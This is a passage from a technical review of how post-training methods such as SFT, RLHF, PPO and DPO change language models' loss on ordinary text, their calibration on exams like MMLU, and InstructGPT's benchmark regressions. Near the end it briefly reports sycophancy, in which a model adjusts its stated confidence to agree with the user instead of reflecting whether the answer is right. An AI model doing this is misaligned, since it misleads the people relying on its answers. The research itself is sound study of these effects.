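Li and colleagues attribute the damage to the different demands of writing a response and predicting other people's documents. A chatbot has to write several hundred coherent tokens towards a goal, and a single bad token can send the rest of the response off course, so it benefits if its own later tokens are predictable. A model that predicts other people's documents has to keep all the uncertainty in those documents. In their account, RLHF makes a model concentrate probability on certain phrases, which then serve as an outline for the response.

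They found these phrases, which they call anchor spans, by sampling 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. They adjusted the sampling so that the base and RLHF models produced a similar variety of short phrases. Even so, the most common ten-token sequence appeared, on average, in about 60% of an RLHF model's responses to a prompt. When the RLHF models continued their own text, the most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models.

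All this describes the model's own responses, and it is less clear why it should affect loss on a Wikipedia article. On human text, the RLHF models gave a non-negligible probability (above 10⁻⁸) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. This doesn't suggest that the models had become narrower everywhere, though the measure is crude, because a distribution can have a long tail and still put too much weight on one token.

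In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found a similar contrast in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They measured entropy, which is the average loss a model would have if its own probabilities were correct. The median was 0.02 nats per token on the model's own chat responses and 1.74 on C4 web text. The same model was thus nearly certain on its own responses and quite uncertain on web text, though these figures don't measure its actual loss on C4.

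Li and colleagues think that, with fixed capacity, some trade-off between acting and predicting is unavoidable. They argue that prompts almost never fully specify what the user wants, so a model that faithfully samples from all possible documents will often produce something else. This explains well why a base model makes a poor assistant, but it is a weaker reason to think that an assistant must be poor at predicting Wikipedia, since the model could behave one way in a chat and another on an encyclopedia page. Their results could equally come from training that did not require the network to keep these behaviors separate.

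### Which tokens carry the rise

The best evidence on which tokens change comes from the chatbots' own answers. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 queries, always choosing its most likely token. They then checked how the base model ranked each token, given the same query and the same answer so far. The base model ranked the token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2%.

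The tokens that the base model ranked lowest were mostly related to style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "sorry". Names, numbers and other factual content mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. *Nudging* (2024) makes the same kind of comparison with larger models and reports that base and tuned models choose different tokens more often where the base model is uncertain. This fits the earlier derivation, in which reward mainly changes a response at points where it could continue in several ways.

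Much of the rise in loss on ordinary text therefore probably occurs at the start of passages and sentences, and wherever the next word is hard to guess. For example, the tuned model may give more probability to starting a sentence with "However", and so less to the word a journalist actually used. This is an inference, because both papers use text that the tuned model wrote.

Loss can also change a lot when the two models agree on the most likely token. Suppose the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.60 and its second 0.30, and the tuned model gives the same two tokens 0.97 and 0.02. Lin and colleagues would count the position as unchanged, but if the human writer used the second token, the loss there would rise from 1.2 to 3.9 nats.

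Rough arithmetic also suggests that the damage extends beyond a few stylistic words. Suppose the loss rises by 0.26 nats per token and only 8% of positions are responsible, about the share outside the base model's top three. The loss at those positions would have to rise by more than 3 nats on average, making the words people wrote about 26 times less probable. That could happen at some openings, but it seems a lot for every such position in a newspaper article.

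### How much is due to SFT

The Falcon models in the table had SFT but no RLHF, and their loss still rose by 0.13 to 0.30 nats per word, so SFT alone can raise loss. Llama 2's loss rose more, but Meta used different data and a different base model, so the difference between the families does not measure how much RLHF added.

Kuribayashi and colleagues include one pair of models that comes closer to isolating the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with SFT and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. The RLHF model has higher perplexity on both corpora (84.2 compared with 73.0 on Dundee, and 44.4 compared with 38.2 on Natural Stories), a difference of about 0.15 nats per word. OpenAI hasn't released the training data for either model, and the models may differ in other ways. The SFT model also has lower perplexity than the GPT-3 base model in the same table (79.7 on Dundee and 44.8 on Natural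 Stories), but OpenAI may have started from a different base model.

SFT can lower perplexity when its examples resemble the test text. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026), small models with SFT on a particular domain had lower perplexity than the general-purpose SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on every dataset tested. A 360-million-parameter model had a perplexity of 16.9 on Wikipedia text after PPO, but without the figure from just before PPO, we can't tell how reinforcement learning affected it.

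Other studies compare the training stages, but not on ordinary text. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) measured the perplexity of Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on its own responses to toxic prompts. Perplexity fell from 7.10 before post-training to 6.32 after SFT and 6.25 after PPO, so SFT accounts for about nine-tenths of the drop. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's method to reasoning and mathematics problems and found that SFT changed the model's token choices considerably more than GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt.

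Reinforcement learning without SFT can cause the same kind of damage, at least on answers the model gave before training. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) tracked models during training on problems with checkable answers and found that the base model's solutions, both right and wrong, became steadily less probable.

Going by these results, SFT probably causes a good part of the rise in loss in a typical chatbot. The only printed figure here for how much RLHF adds on ordinary text is the 0.15-nat difference between two OpenAI models, and it is unclear exactly how those models are related.

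### Chat templates, openings and memorised text

Developers train chatbots on conversations in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. Ordinary text has no such markers, so a tuned model might predict a plain news story badly because the format is unfamiliar, even if it could predict the same story well in another format.

The format affects a tuned model's probabilities. G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the same answers as assistant turns, as user turns and without a template. Its entropy was lowest on assistant turns, while the base model's changed only modestly. But adding the template wouldn't make the test fair, because the loss on a novel in the assistant's turn measures how likely an assistant is to write that novel. Kuribayashi and colleagues told the tuned models to predict the next word and reached the same conclusions about reading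 times. This makes confusion about the task a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in perplexity comes from format.

The average rise in loss is probably larger over a short passage than over a long document. This would follow if the two models differ most near the start of an answer and the same is true of other text. The figures in the table come from isolated sentences, so they may overstate the rise on whole articles, even when the first words are left out.

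A base model may have seen the test text many times and memorised parts of it. Post-training could disturb that memory and raise the loss on those passages, even if the model's general ability to predict text stayed intact. Li and colleagues handle this problem well by including news and papers that appeared after the models were developed, and the RLHF models did worse on those too. Kuribayashi and colleagues acknowledge that their corpora may have leaked into the training data, but set the issue aside.

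### What a clean comparison needs

A clean comparison would take one base model and measure its loss on the same held-out text before SFT, after SFT, and after RLHF. The text should resemble the pretraining data but be recent enough that the base model can't have seen it. Repeating RLHF from the same SFT model with different values of $\beta$ and different random seeds would show how much the result depends on these settings. Li and colleagues list the lack of repeated runs as a limitation of their work and cite the cost.

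Each model should get the same amount of preceding text. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) split documents into chunks as long as each model's maximum input. If post-training had extended that maximum, the tuned model would have more context for many tokens and could have a lower loss for that reason alone. Bits per byte, used in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), is a better unit than nats per token for comparing rises in loss across model families with different vocabularies. It is the total loss in base-2 logarithms divided by the number of bytes in the text. At four bytes per token, a rise of 0.1 nats per token is 0.036 bits per byte.

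The researcher should also report results with and without the chat template, and publish the loss on every token, not just the average. Readers could then see whether the rise comes from the first few words, a small number of very improbable ones, or the text as a whole. Fitting a temperature on separate text would show how much of the rise is simple overconfidence.

Much of this can already be done with OLMo 3, an open 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from before and after each stage of post-training. G. and Lindsey used these checkpoints to measure entropy, and measuring loss would take no new training. However, the stages after SFT are direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The checkpoints could therefore show how a current recipe affects loss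 on ordinary text, but not how PPO with a learned reward affected it in InstructGPT.

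## Calibration before and after post-training

Researchers have compared calibration before and after post-training much more often than they have compared loss on ordinary text. On multiple-choice exams, base models are usually close to calibrated when the prompt includes a few worked examples, and the chatbots made from them are usually overconfident. It is less clear which stage of training causes the overconfidence, because SFT can cause it without any reinforcement learning and studies disagree about whether PPO makes it worse.

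### GPT-4's calibration plots

The best-known evidence is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. For every question in a subset of MMLU, OpenAI took the log-probability that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. It sorted these probabilities into bins and computed how often the letters in each bin were correct.

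The base model's ECE is 0.007, so its probabilities differ from the true frequencies by less than one percentage point on average. The post-trained model's ECE is 0.074, about ten times as large. In its plot, the bins between 10% and 40% lie much closer to the diagonal than those between 60% and 90%. A letter with a probability above 50% is always the model's first choice, so the largest gaps are among answers that the model would give.

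These figures aren't directly comparable with most other published ECEs. OpenAI appears to have counted all four letters for each question, whereas most researchers count only the model's first choice. For example, if a model assigns a probability of 0.94 to its first choice and 0.02 to each of the other letters, and the first choice is right 70% of the time, the ECE is 0.24 when only first choices are counted. When all four letters are counted, the first choice still has a gap of 0.24 between probability and accuracy, but the other letters are each right 10% of the time and have gaps of 0.08, so the average is 0.12. The four-letter ECE is half the usual one whenever a model is overconfident in its first choice and underconfident in the rest. If GPT-4 follows this pattern, its 0.074 corresponds to about 0.15 by the usual method.

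An ECE of 0.074 is also large for a model that makes few mistakes. If a model always puts all its probability on one letter, its four-letter ECE is half its error rate, which is the most that overconfidence alone can produce. The base model scored 86.4% on all of MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, and complete certainty at that accuracy would give an ECE of 0.068. The post-trained model's ECE is slightly higher, so it probably scored below 86.4% on the subset. At 75% accuracy, complete certainty would give an ECE of 0.125, and 0.074 would be a little over half of that.

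### What the plots leave open

OpenAI doesn't say how many questions the subset contains, how it chose them, or how accurate either model was on them. The choice of questions could greatly affect the measured calibration. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) reports the ECE of Llama-2-Chat 70B, an RLHF model, on each of MMLU's 57 subjects. It ranged from 0.05 on high-school government and politics to 0.37 on moral scenarios, with an unweighted average of about 0.17. Some subjects have only about 100 questions, so part of this spread is chance. Still, a developer who picked different subjects could easily report an ECE twice as large.

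The plots also show the model only before and after post-training, not at any step in between. The post-trained model's plot is labeled "ppo", but OpenAI also describes extra SFT data on safety topics and rewards from GPT-4 classifiers that check whether a response follows a written rubric. Any of these could have affected the letter probabilities.

Finally, the plots cover a single task. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) reprints them but warns that calibration on multiple-choice questions differs from calibration of freely generated text. OpenAI published no equivalent plot for open-ended questions or for next-token prediction on ordinary documents.

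### Exam scores that barely moved

OpenAI tested the base and RLHF versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%. OpenAI took this as a sign that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability.

Scores on individual exams changed a lot, which the average does not show. They rose on 13 exams and fell on 15. AP Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, while AP Microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%. Much of this is probably noise, because many of the exams are short. For example, the rise from 20% to 32% on the AMC 12 mathematics competition is three more right answers out of 25.

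GPT-4 may well have kept its knowledge and lost only its calibration, but the two results can't confirm this because OpenAI obtained them by different procedures. In the exams, the model followed worked examples in the prompt, writing an explanation and then giving a letter, and the score depended only on whether that letter was right. The calibration plots use the probabilities the model assigned to the letters. Without accuracy figures for the MMLU subset, we can't rule out that the post-trained model also chose the wrong letter more often, in which case some of the rise in ECE could come from lower accuracy at the same level of confidence.

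Post-training also improved some results. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model scored only slightly higher than GPT-3.5, but the RLHF model scored much higher. OpenAI says it did not check whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions.

### What a letter's probability means after RLHF

A base model's probability for the letter B is a prediction of how the text continues. After an exam question and the word "Answer:", the next letter is usually the correct one, so the prediction is also an estimate of the probability that B is right. After RLHF, it is no longer such an estimate. If the evidence favours B by 80 to 20 and the user wants a single answer, the best policy is to answer B every time. A model that did so would look badly overconfident in OpenAI's plots, even if it could still distinguish an 80% case from a 99% one.

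On this interpretation, the plots don't show that RLHF makes a model misrepresent its uncertainty to users, because OpenAI took the confidence from the token probabilities and did not ask the model how sure it was. The change still matters to anyone who uses those probabilities to decide which answers to check.

RLHF could in principle preserve calibration in what the model writes if raters rewarded "probably B" and "certainly B" in proportion to how often each turned out to be right. But fitting a reward model to pairwise preferences doesn't ensure that it rewards them in that proportion. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argues that most benchmarks also encourage guessing, because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer and a model can therefore only gain by guessing.

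Some loss of calibration is arguably desirable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never states a falsehood, but it is a poor model of text. For example, when a biography gives its subject's date of birth, a calibrated model that hasn't learned the date spreads its probability over all the plausible ones, so if it has to generate a date, it will nearly always be wrong. A chatbot that replies "I don't know" is more useful, but it gives almost no probability to the biography's actual words.

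*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses GPT-4's plots to illustrate this trade-off, in which post-training reduces false statements but worsens calibration. The plots illustrate it only loosely, because overconfidence on multiple-choice questions doesn't make a model less likely to invent a date of birth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also measures miscalibration at a single probability threshold. Calibration at that threshold is a weaker requirement than a low ECE, because a model could meet it and still have badly wrong probabilities elsewhere.

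### How to test a base model

A base model's calibration depends heavily on the prompt. He et al. used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence, without rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters to sum to one. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the Llama base models were underconfident and had a high ECE, because they put much of their probability on answers that didn't begin with one of those letters.

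With five worked examples in the prompt, the base models put nearly all their probability on the answer letters, and their confidence was well calibrated on MMLU without further adjustment. Ending the prompt with an opening bracket, which a letter would naturally follow, had a similar but smaller effect. Testing base models without examples can therefore show poor calibration that has little to do with their knowledge.

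In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked calibration during pretraining using Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints. They had the models predict a token at a random position in each of 100,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of English text on which the models had trained. All eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, had an ECE below 0.1. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, ECE dropped very early in training and then stayed low while accuracy kept rising, as one would expect from training on log loss.

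All the Pythia models scored only slightly better than chance on MMLU. The larger ones had a lower ECE only because their confidence was lower, and so closer to their accuracy. Nakkiran and colleagues, who measured confidence by sampling, found that base models are also well calibrated on open-ended questions.

### Overconfidence without reinforcement learning

He and colleagues compared Llama-1 with Vicuna, a chatbot that its developers made by fine-tuning Llama on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They used SFT alone, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. These are the results for the 33-billion-parameter versions on MMLU, with five worked examples in the prompt:

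| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 33B | 57.76% | 58.04% | 0.28 |
| Vicuna 33B | 58.63% | 76.30% | 17.67 |

Vicuna was slightly more accurate and far more confident. ECE is always at least the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, so Vicuna's was at least 0.176. Imitating example responses is therefore enough to make a model overconfident. Vicuna may have picked up some of its assertive style from ChatGPT, which had been through RLHF, but Vicuna's own training used an ordinary next-token loss throughout.

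He et al. found the same pattern more widely. They tested Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters on seven tasks, including commonsense questions, logic puzzles and the detection of toxic comments, and compared them with their tuned versions, Vicuna or Llama-2-Chat. Averaged over the tasks, every tuned model had a higher ECE than its base model. Tuning also affected accuracy in the smaller models, but this difference shrank or even reversed as size increased, while the difference in calibration did not shrink. Worked examples had helped the base models a great deal but barely improved the tuned ones.

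### Why imitation makes a model overconfident

SFT uses the same proper scoring rule as pretraining, so it may seem odd that it damages calibration. He and colleagues explain it by splitting the probability of a response into two factors. Let $F$ be the format of the response, such as starting directly with a letter. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x,F)\;p(F\mid x)$$

where $p(F\mid x)$ is the probability that the model uses that format, and $p(y\mid x,F)$ is the probability of the answer once the format is settled. For example, the format might have a probability of 0.5, and B might have 0.6 within it. Ideally, training would raise the format's probability to nearly 1 and leave B at 0.6. Worked examples in the prompt do roughly this to a base model.

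SFT examples change both factors. Each one shows the preferred format, but it also shows a single answer to a question, with no sign that anyone was in doubt. He and colleagues tested whether this explains the overconfidence by fine-tuning Llama-1 13B on a simple task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. The answer took the form "(A)" or "(B)", with some variation in the brackets and labels, and they trained three versions:

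- with a loss only on the opening bracket, which teaches the format
- with a loss only on the letter, which teaches the answer
- with a loss on both

They then tested all three versions on MMLU without worked examples. The version trained on the bracket had almost the same accuracy, confidence and ECE as the base model did when given five examples. Both versions trained on the letter were overconfident.

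Training the model on answers about whether two questions are duplicates also raised its confidence across MMLU, including in unrelated subjects such as anatomy and law. The theory of preference collapse similarly requires overconfidence to carry over from chat responses to exam answers. This experiment makes that more plausible, though it used SFT and not RLHF. He and colleagues present their format-only training as a proof of concept, because the format of an open-ended response can't be cleanly separated from the answer.

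A proper loss function can still produce this result, because it rewards accurate probabilities on the training examples, in the proportions in which they appear. A model trained for several passes over a few thousand examples can memorise their answers. Full confidence then gives the lowest loss on those examples, but it is too high for new questions. Similarly, the test loss of the image classifier in Guo and colleagues' experiment rose while its error rate fell.

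### How the choice of examples affects the damage

Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for three passes over either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses generated by a GPT model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. To compare the two datasets, they used the same number of examples from each. In almost every run, ECE got worse with more passes, while accuracy stayed roughly stable.

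Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant did. One pass over OpenAssistant improved calibration on MMLU, perhaps because the model had become better at following the exam's instructions, but calibration then worsened quickly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the two datasets differ in their effects because OpenAssistant is more varied. Alpaca was built from just 175 seed tasks, and when they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed tight clusters while OpenAssistant's were more spread out. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition.

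The training method also affected calibration. With LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of additional ones, calibration worsened only slightly during training, often by about 0.001 in ECE. Full fine-tuning on the same data made it visibly worse. LoRA's low-rank updates can't change the model's predictions as freely, which presumably limits how far the model can memorise the examples.

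Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration on ordinary text, which hardly anyone else has done. After each training stage, they tested the model on MMLU, on predicting the next token in the Pile, and on predicting the first token of names in Wikipedia articles. Calibration changed in the same direction on all three. SFT therefore affects a model's probabilities outside exam questions, which is consistent with the rise in loss on ordinary text after post-training. Their ECE doesn't measure the size of that rise, because it considers only the most likely token at each position. They also put "Finish this sentence:" before the text, so a tuned model may have treated the test as a request from a user.

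### What PPO adds

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) includes an early measurement of an RLHF model's calibration. In a quick experiment, a model trained to be helpful and harmless looked very miscalibrated compared with the base models. Applying a single temperature removed most of the error on several tasks, though the paper notes that more intensive training might do damage that changing the temperature can't repair.

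Two studies separated PPO's effect from that of SFT by measuring an SFT model again after PPO. They reached different results from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama:

| | He and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SFT data | AlpacaFarm, 10,000 examples | Alpaca |
| Source of preferences | People | GPT-4 |
| Test | MMLU, no worked examples | The Pile, Wikipedia names, MMLU |
| Effect of PPO | Confidence rose further | No significant rise in ECE |

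Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLHF might not further harm the calibration of a model that has already had instruction tuning. But they ran PPO with LoRA to reduce computation, and LoRA had also prevented most of the damage from SFT, so their result may reflect LoRA more than PPO. They also limited responses to 128 tokens and started PPO from the Alpaca model, which was the worst calibrated, so its calibration may have had less room to get worse.

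The result from He et al. comes from only one SFT checkpoint and the PPO checkpoint trained from it. A rise in confidence is harmful only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. They report that confidence increased at every stage of training regardless of how accuracy changed, which suggests that PPO did some harm. They don't report how the size of the effect depends on the KL penalty or the length of training.

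*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) starts reward-model and RLHF training from versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B that had SFT but no RLHF, which is a good way to isolate the effect of reward. It tests two modified forms of PPO on six datasets covering mathematics, science, commonsense and professional knowledge. Besides ECE and accuracy, it measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. This measure depends only on the order of the confidences, so uniform sharpening wouldn't affect it. When the models reason before answering, GPT-4o extracts the confidence score from the response. The experiments therefore concern the confidence that models state in writing, and can't settle the disagreement over letter probabilities.

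### DPO and training on right answers

For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the loss in direct preference optimization (DPO) is

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The bracketed term is how much the log-odds between the two responses have changed since training began. If the correct answer is always the preferred one, a larger change lowers the loss, so the optimum is complete certainty. He et al. make the same point about reward models fitted to pairs that differ only in correctness.

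Human preferences are noisier than this, which limits how far the loss pushes the log-odds, but the limit can be very high. Suppose labelers prefer the right answer 90% of the time. The loss is then lowest when $\beta$ times the bracket is 2.2. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the log-odds would have to move by 44 nats, which would make the model practically certain. Real training runs stop long before that, but nothing in the loss makes them stop where confidence matches accuracy.

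Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. For DPO, they used $\beta = 0.05$ and paired correct labels with randomly chosen wrong ones, or with an empty response for mathematics and trivia questions. They report that SFT gave well-calibrated confidence, but reinforcement learning and DPO made calibration worse. In their explanation, SFT fits probabilities to the data, while the other methods exploit the reward.

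This result probably differs from the findings on Vicuna and Alpaca, where SFT harmed calibration, because the training data were different. Xie and colleagues trained on correct labels for particular tasks, such as classifying news stories, and measured confidence on tasks of the same kind. Log loss rewards calibration in this situation. Vicuna was trained on general conversations and then tested on an academic exam. SFT can improve calibration on the task used for training, but training on chat responses makes it worse on other tasks.

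They also started from a different kind of model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training and was badly calibrated. In the first confidence bin they list for it, its average confidence on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was 0.94, but its accuracy was 55%. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the figures were 0.79 and 45%. This model therefore had calibration errors for SFT to correct that a base model would probably not have had.

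The evidence is less detailed for DPO on ordinary preference data. Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration a universal issue across models and preference-training methods. Across these studies, SFT on general chat data is the best-supported cause of overconfidence. Training for reward probably adds to it, and probably adds more when it updates all the weights.

### Cases where calibration improves

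Post-training sometimes lowers ECE. He et al. found cases where, without worked examples, the base model was underconfident and the tuned version had lower ECE. Tuning had taught the model to begin its response with a letter, so more of its probability counted towards the answer. Adding worked examples usually removed this advantage because only the base model improved. On HellaSwag, for instance, the tuned models could lose the good calibration they had shown without examples.

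The fairer comparison depends on the purpose. The tuned model may work better for getting usable confidence scores from a short prompt. But to measure how post-training changed the model's probabilities, researchers should give the base model examples first, so that the comparison doesn't mostly reflect format.

When He and colleagues repeated the MMLU test with the questions laid out as a conversation, the tuned models were still poorly calibrated. Without examples, they were underconfident when they had to give a plain letter and overconfident when the letter followed a bracket. Worked examples did help in this format, but only enough to bring calibration to the level the tuned models had reached in the plain format.

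A model's confidence also depends on who appears to be speaking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 result in which instruction-tuned models were significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own output than in the same answer from the user. G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements, which were lowest on text in the assistant's turn, are consistent with this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also connect RLHF with sycophancy, where a model adjusts its confidence to agree with the user rather than to reflect whether the answer is right. A model could therefore appear better calibrated on a neutral exam question than in a conversation where the user has already suggested an answer.

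### Newer models

Overconfidence persists in newer open models. Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, which Google released in 2025, has an average ECE of 0.24 across MMLU's 57 subjects, compared with 0.17 for Llama-2-Chat 70B. The two figures come from different test setups, so they don't show that calibration has got worse.

Developers of the largest models have both the base model and the finished one, so they could easily repeat OpenAI's comparison, but they have largely stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that post-training will keep harming calibration as long as developers optimise accuracy without measuring calibration. For most current models, outsiders can't use letter probabilities to check for this harm because they have no access to the base model.

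## InstructGPT's benchmark regressions and the pretraining mix

Training GPT-3 with PPO alone lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Adding the pretraining loss to the PPO objective, a method called PPO-ptx, recovered most of the lost points when the prompt included worked examples, and labelers liked the responses about as much as before. Without worked examples, the recovery was less consistent, and one test showed almost none. Nearly all of this evidence is benchmark scores. The InstructGPT paper reports no pretraining losses and does not test calibration.

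### The alignment tax

Ouyang and colleagues call these regressions an alignment tax, meaning capability that a model loses on other tasks because of alignment training. The term is older than their paper and usually has a broader meaning. *pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and its popularity to Paul Christiano, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, and applies the term to any extra burden of making a system safe, including delay and expense. An Alignment Forum entry by markovial and Dakara describes a range from no tax, where a developer loses nothing by aligning a system and so has no reason to deploy an unaligned one, to the maximum tax, where the system loses all of its performance when aligned.

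*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who also worked on InstructGPT, separates lost performance from development costs and delays. Leike suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation the aligned model needs to regain its old score. If it always has to generate two responses and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. The InstructGPT results are in benchmark points, which can't be converted into extra computation without further experiments.

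Just before InstructGPT, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that alignment reduced large models' performance very little. But their intervention was much milder than InstructGPT's training. They used a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 example conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt made small models worse at writing Python code and made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters better at it. It slightly lowered scores at every size on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive methods might reduce performance more.

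### Scores at 175 billion parameters

Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with an SFT baseline, a model trained with PPO alone, and a PPO-ptx model, which is what they normally mean by "InstructGPT". Five of their tests cover reading comprehension, translation and the continuation of short passages:

- SQuADv2 has questions about a background paragraph, some of which the paragraph doesn't answer.
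- DROP has questions that require reasoning about a passage, such as which of several age groups is the second largest.
- QuAC has a series of questions about one paragraph.
- The translation test uses French sentences with English reference translations.
- HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Test | Worked examples | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
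| SQuADv2 | yes | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | yes | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP | no | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| QuAC | yes | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| QuAC | no | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| French to English | yes | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| French to English | no | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
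| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

HellaSwag scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly. Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. The rest are F1 scores, which combine the share of the response's words found in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words found in the response.

With worked examples in the prompt, PPO lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing in pretraining data reversed all of the decline on SQuADv2 and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation. Without examples, it reversed about 70% of the decline on translation but recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP.

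F1 scoring may explain part of the DROP result. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model replies with a ten-word sentence containing those three words, its F1 is 0.46 even though the reply is right. Worked examples show the model that it should give a bare answer. The SFT baseline fits this explanation, since it trails GPT-3 by 12 points without examples and slightly beats it with them. But the paper doesn't report response lengths, so this is a guess.

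On HellaSwag, the PPO-ptx model beat GPT-3 by about 3 points. The test has over 10,000 questions, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A model's answer is the ending with the lowest average loss per token, so better next-token prediction can raise the score directly. The PPO-ptx model had also trained on about two million more pretraining examples than GPT-3. We can't tell how much of the gain came from this extra text alone without a version of GPT-3 trained on the same text with no reward.

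PPO also lowered the score on WSC, which tests whether a model can tell which noun a pronoun refers to, by 14 points when the prompt included worked examples. The pretraining mix recovered nearly all of that drop, but the test has only 104 questions.

PPO improved some benchmark scores. On RTE, a test of whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 56% to 70%, though the test has only 277 questions. Summaries of news articles also overlapped more with the reference summaries.

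### The SFT baseline is not the starting point

The PPO models in the table did not start from the SFT baseline, although the columns look like successive stages of training. The baseline was trained for 16 passes over the labelers' demonstrations. PPO started from a model trained for only two passes, with 10% pretraining data mixed in. The paper gives no benchmark scores for that model, so the table doesn't show how many points it lost during PPO.

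It also means that even the model trained with "PPO alone" had seen some pretraining text during the earlier SFT stage, though none during reinforcement learning. Both PPO models started from the same kind of checkpoint and used the same reward model, so the difference between their scores reasonably measures the mix's effect. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ouyang and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the final checkpoints by labelers' ratings, so the two models may have used different rates.

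### Smaller models

The mix worked at every size on SQuADv2 with worked examples. Without examples, it worked only on the largest model:

| Parameters | Worked examples | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | yes | 58.9 | 48.1 | 58.3 |
| 6 billion | yes | 62.3 | 52.3 | 63.8 |
| 175 billion | yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| 1.3 billion | no | 52.0 | 45.4 | 45.5 |
| 6 billion | no | 58.7 | 47.4 | 47.2 |
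| 175 billion | no | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |

On DROP without worked examples, the mix left the smallest model's score at 14.7 and lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's from 12.3 to 10.6. The evidence that the pretraining mix offsets the alignment tax is therefore much stronger for prompts with worked examples.

### The pretraining term in the objective

PPO-ptx tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}}}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\left[\log\pi^{\mathrm{RL}}(x)\right]$$

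The first average is the ordinary RLHF objective, computed on customers' prompts. The second is the log-probability the policy assigns to text from the pretraining data, which is the pretraining objective again. The constant $\gamma$ sets the weight of this second term. When $\gamma$ is zero, the method is plain PPO.

The "Thanks!" example shows how the new term works. People reply "You're welcome" 60% of the time, the reward for that reply is 0.05 higher than for the alternatives, and $\beta$ is 0.02, so the optimal policy gives it a probability of 0.95. Now suppose, artificially, that the same exchange also appears in the pretraining text, as often as it does among the chat prompts.

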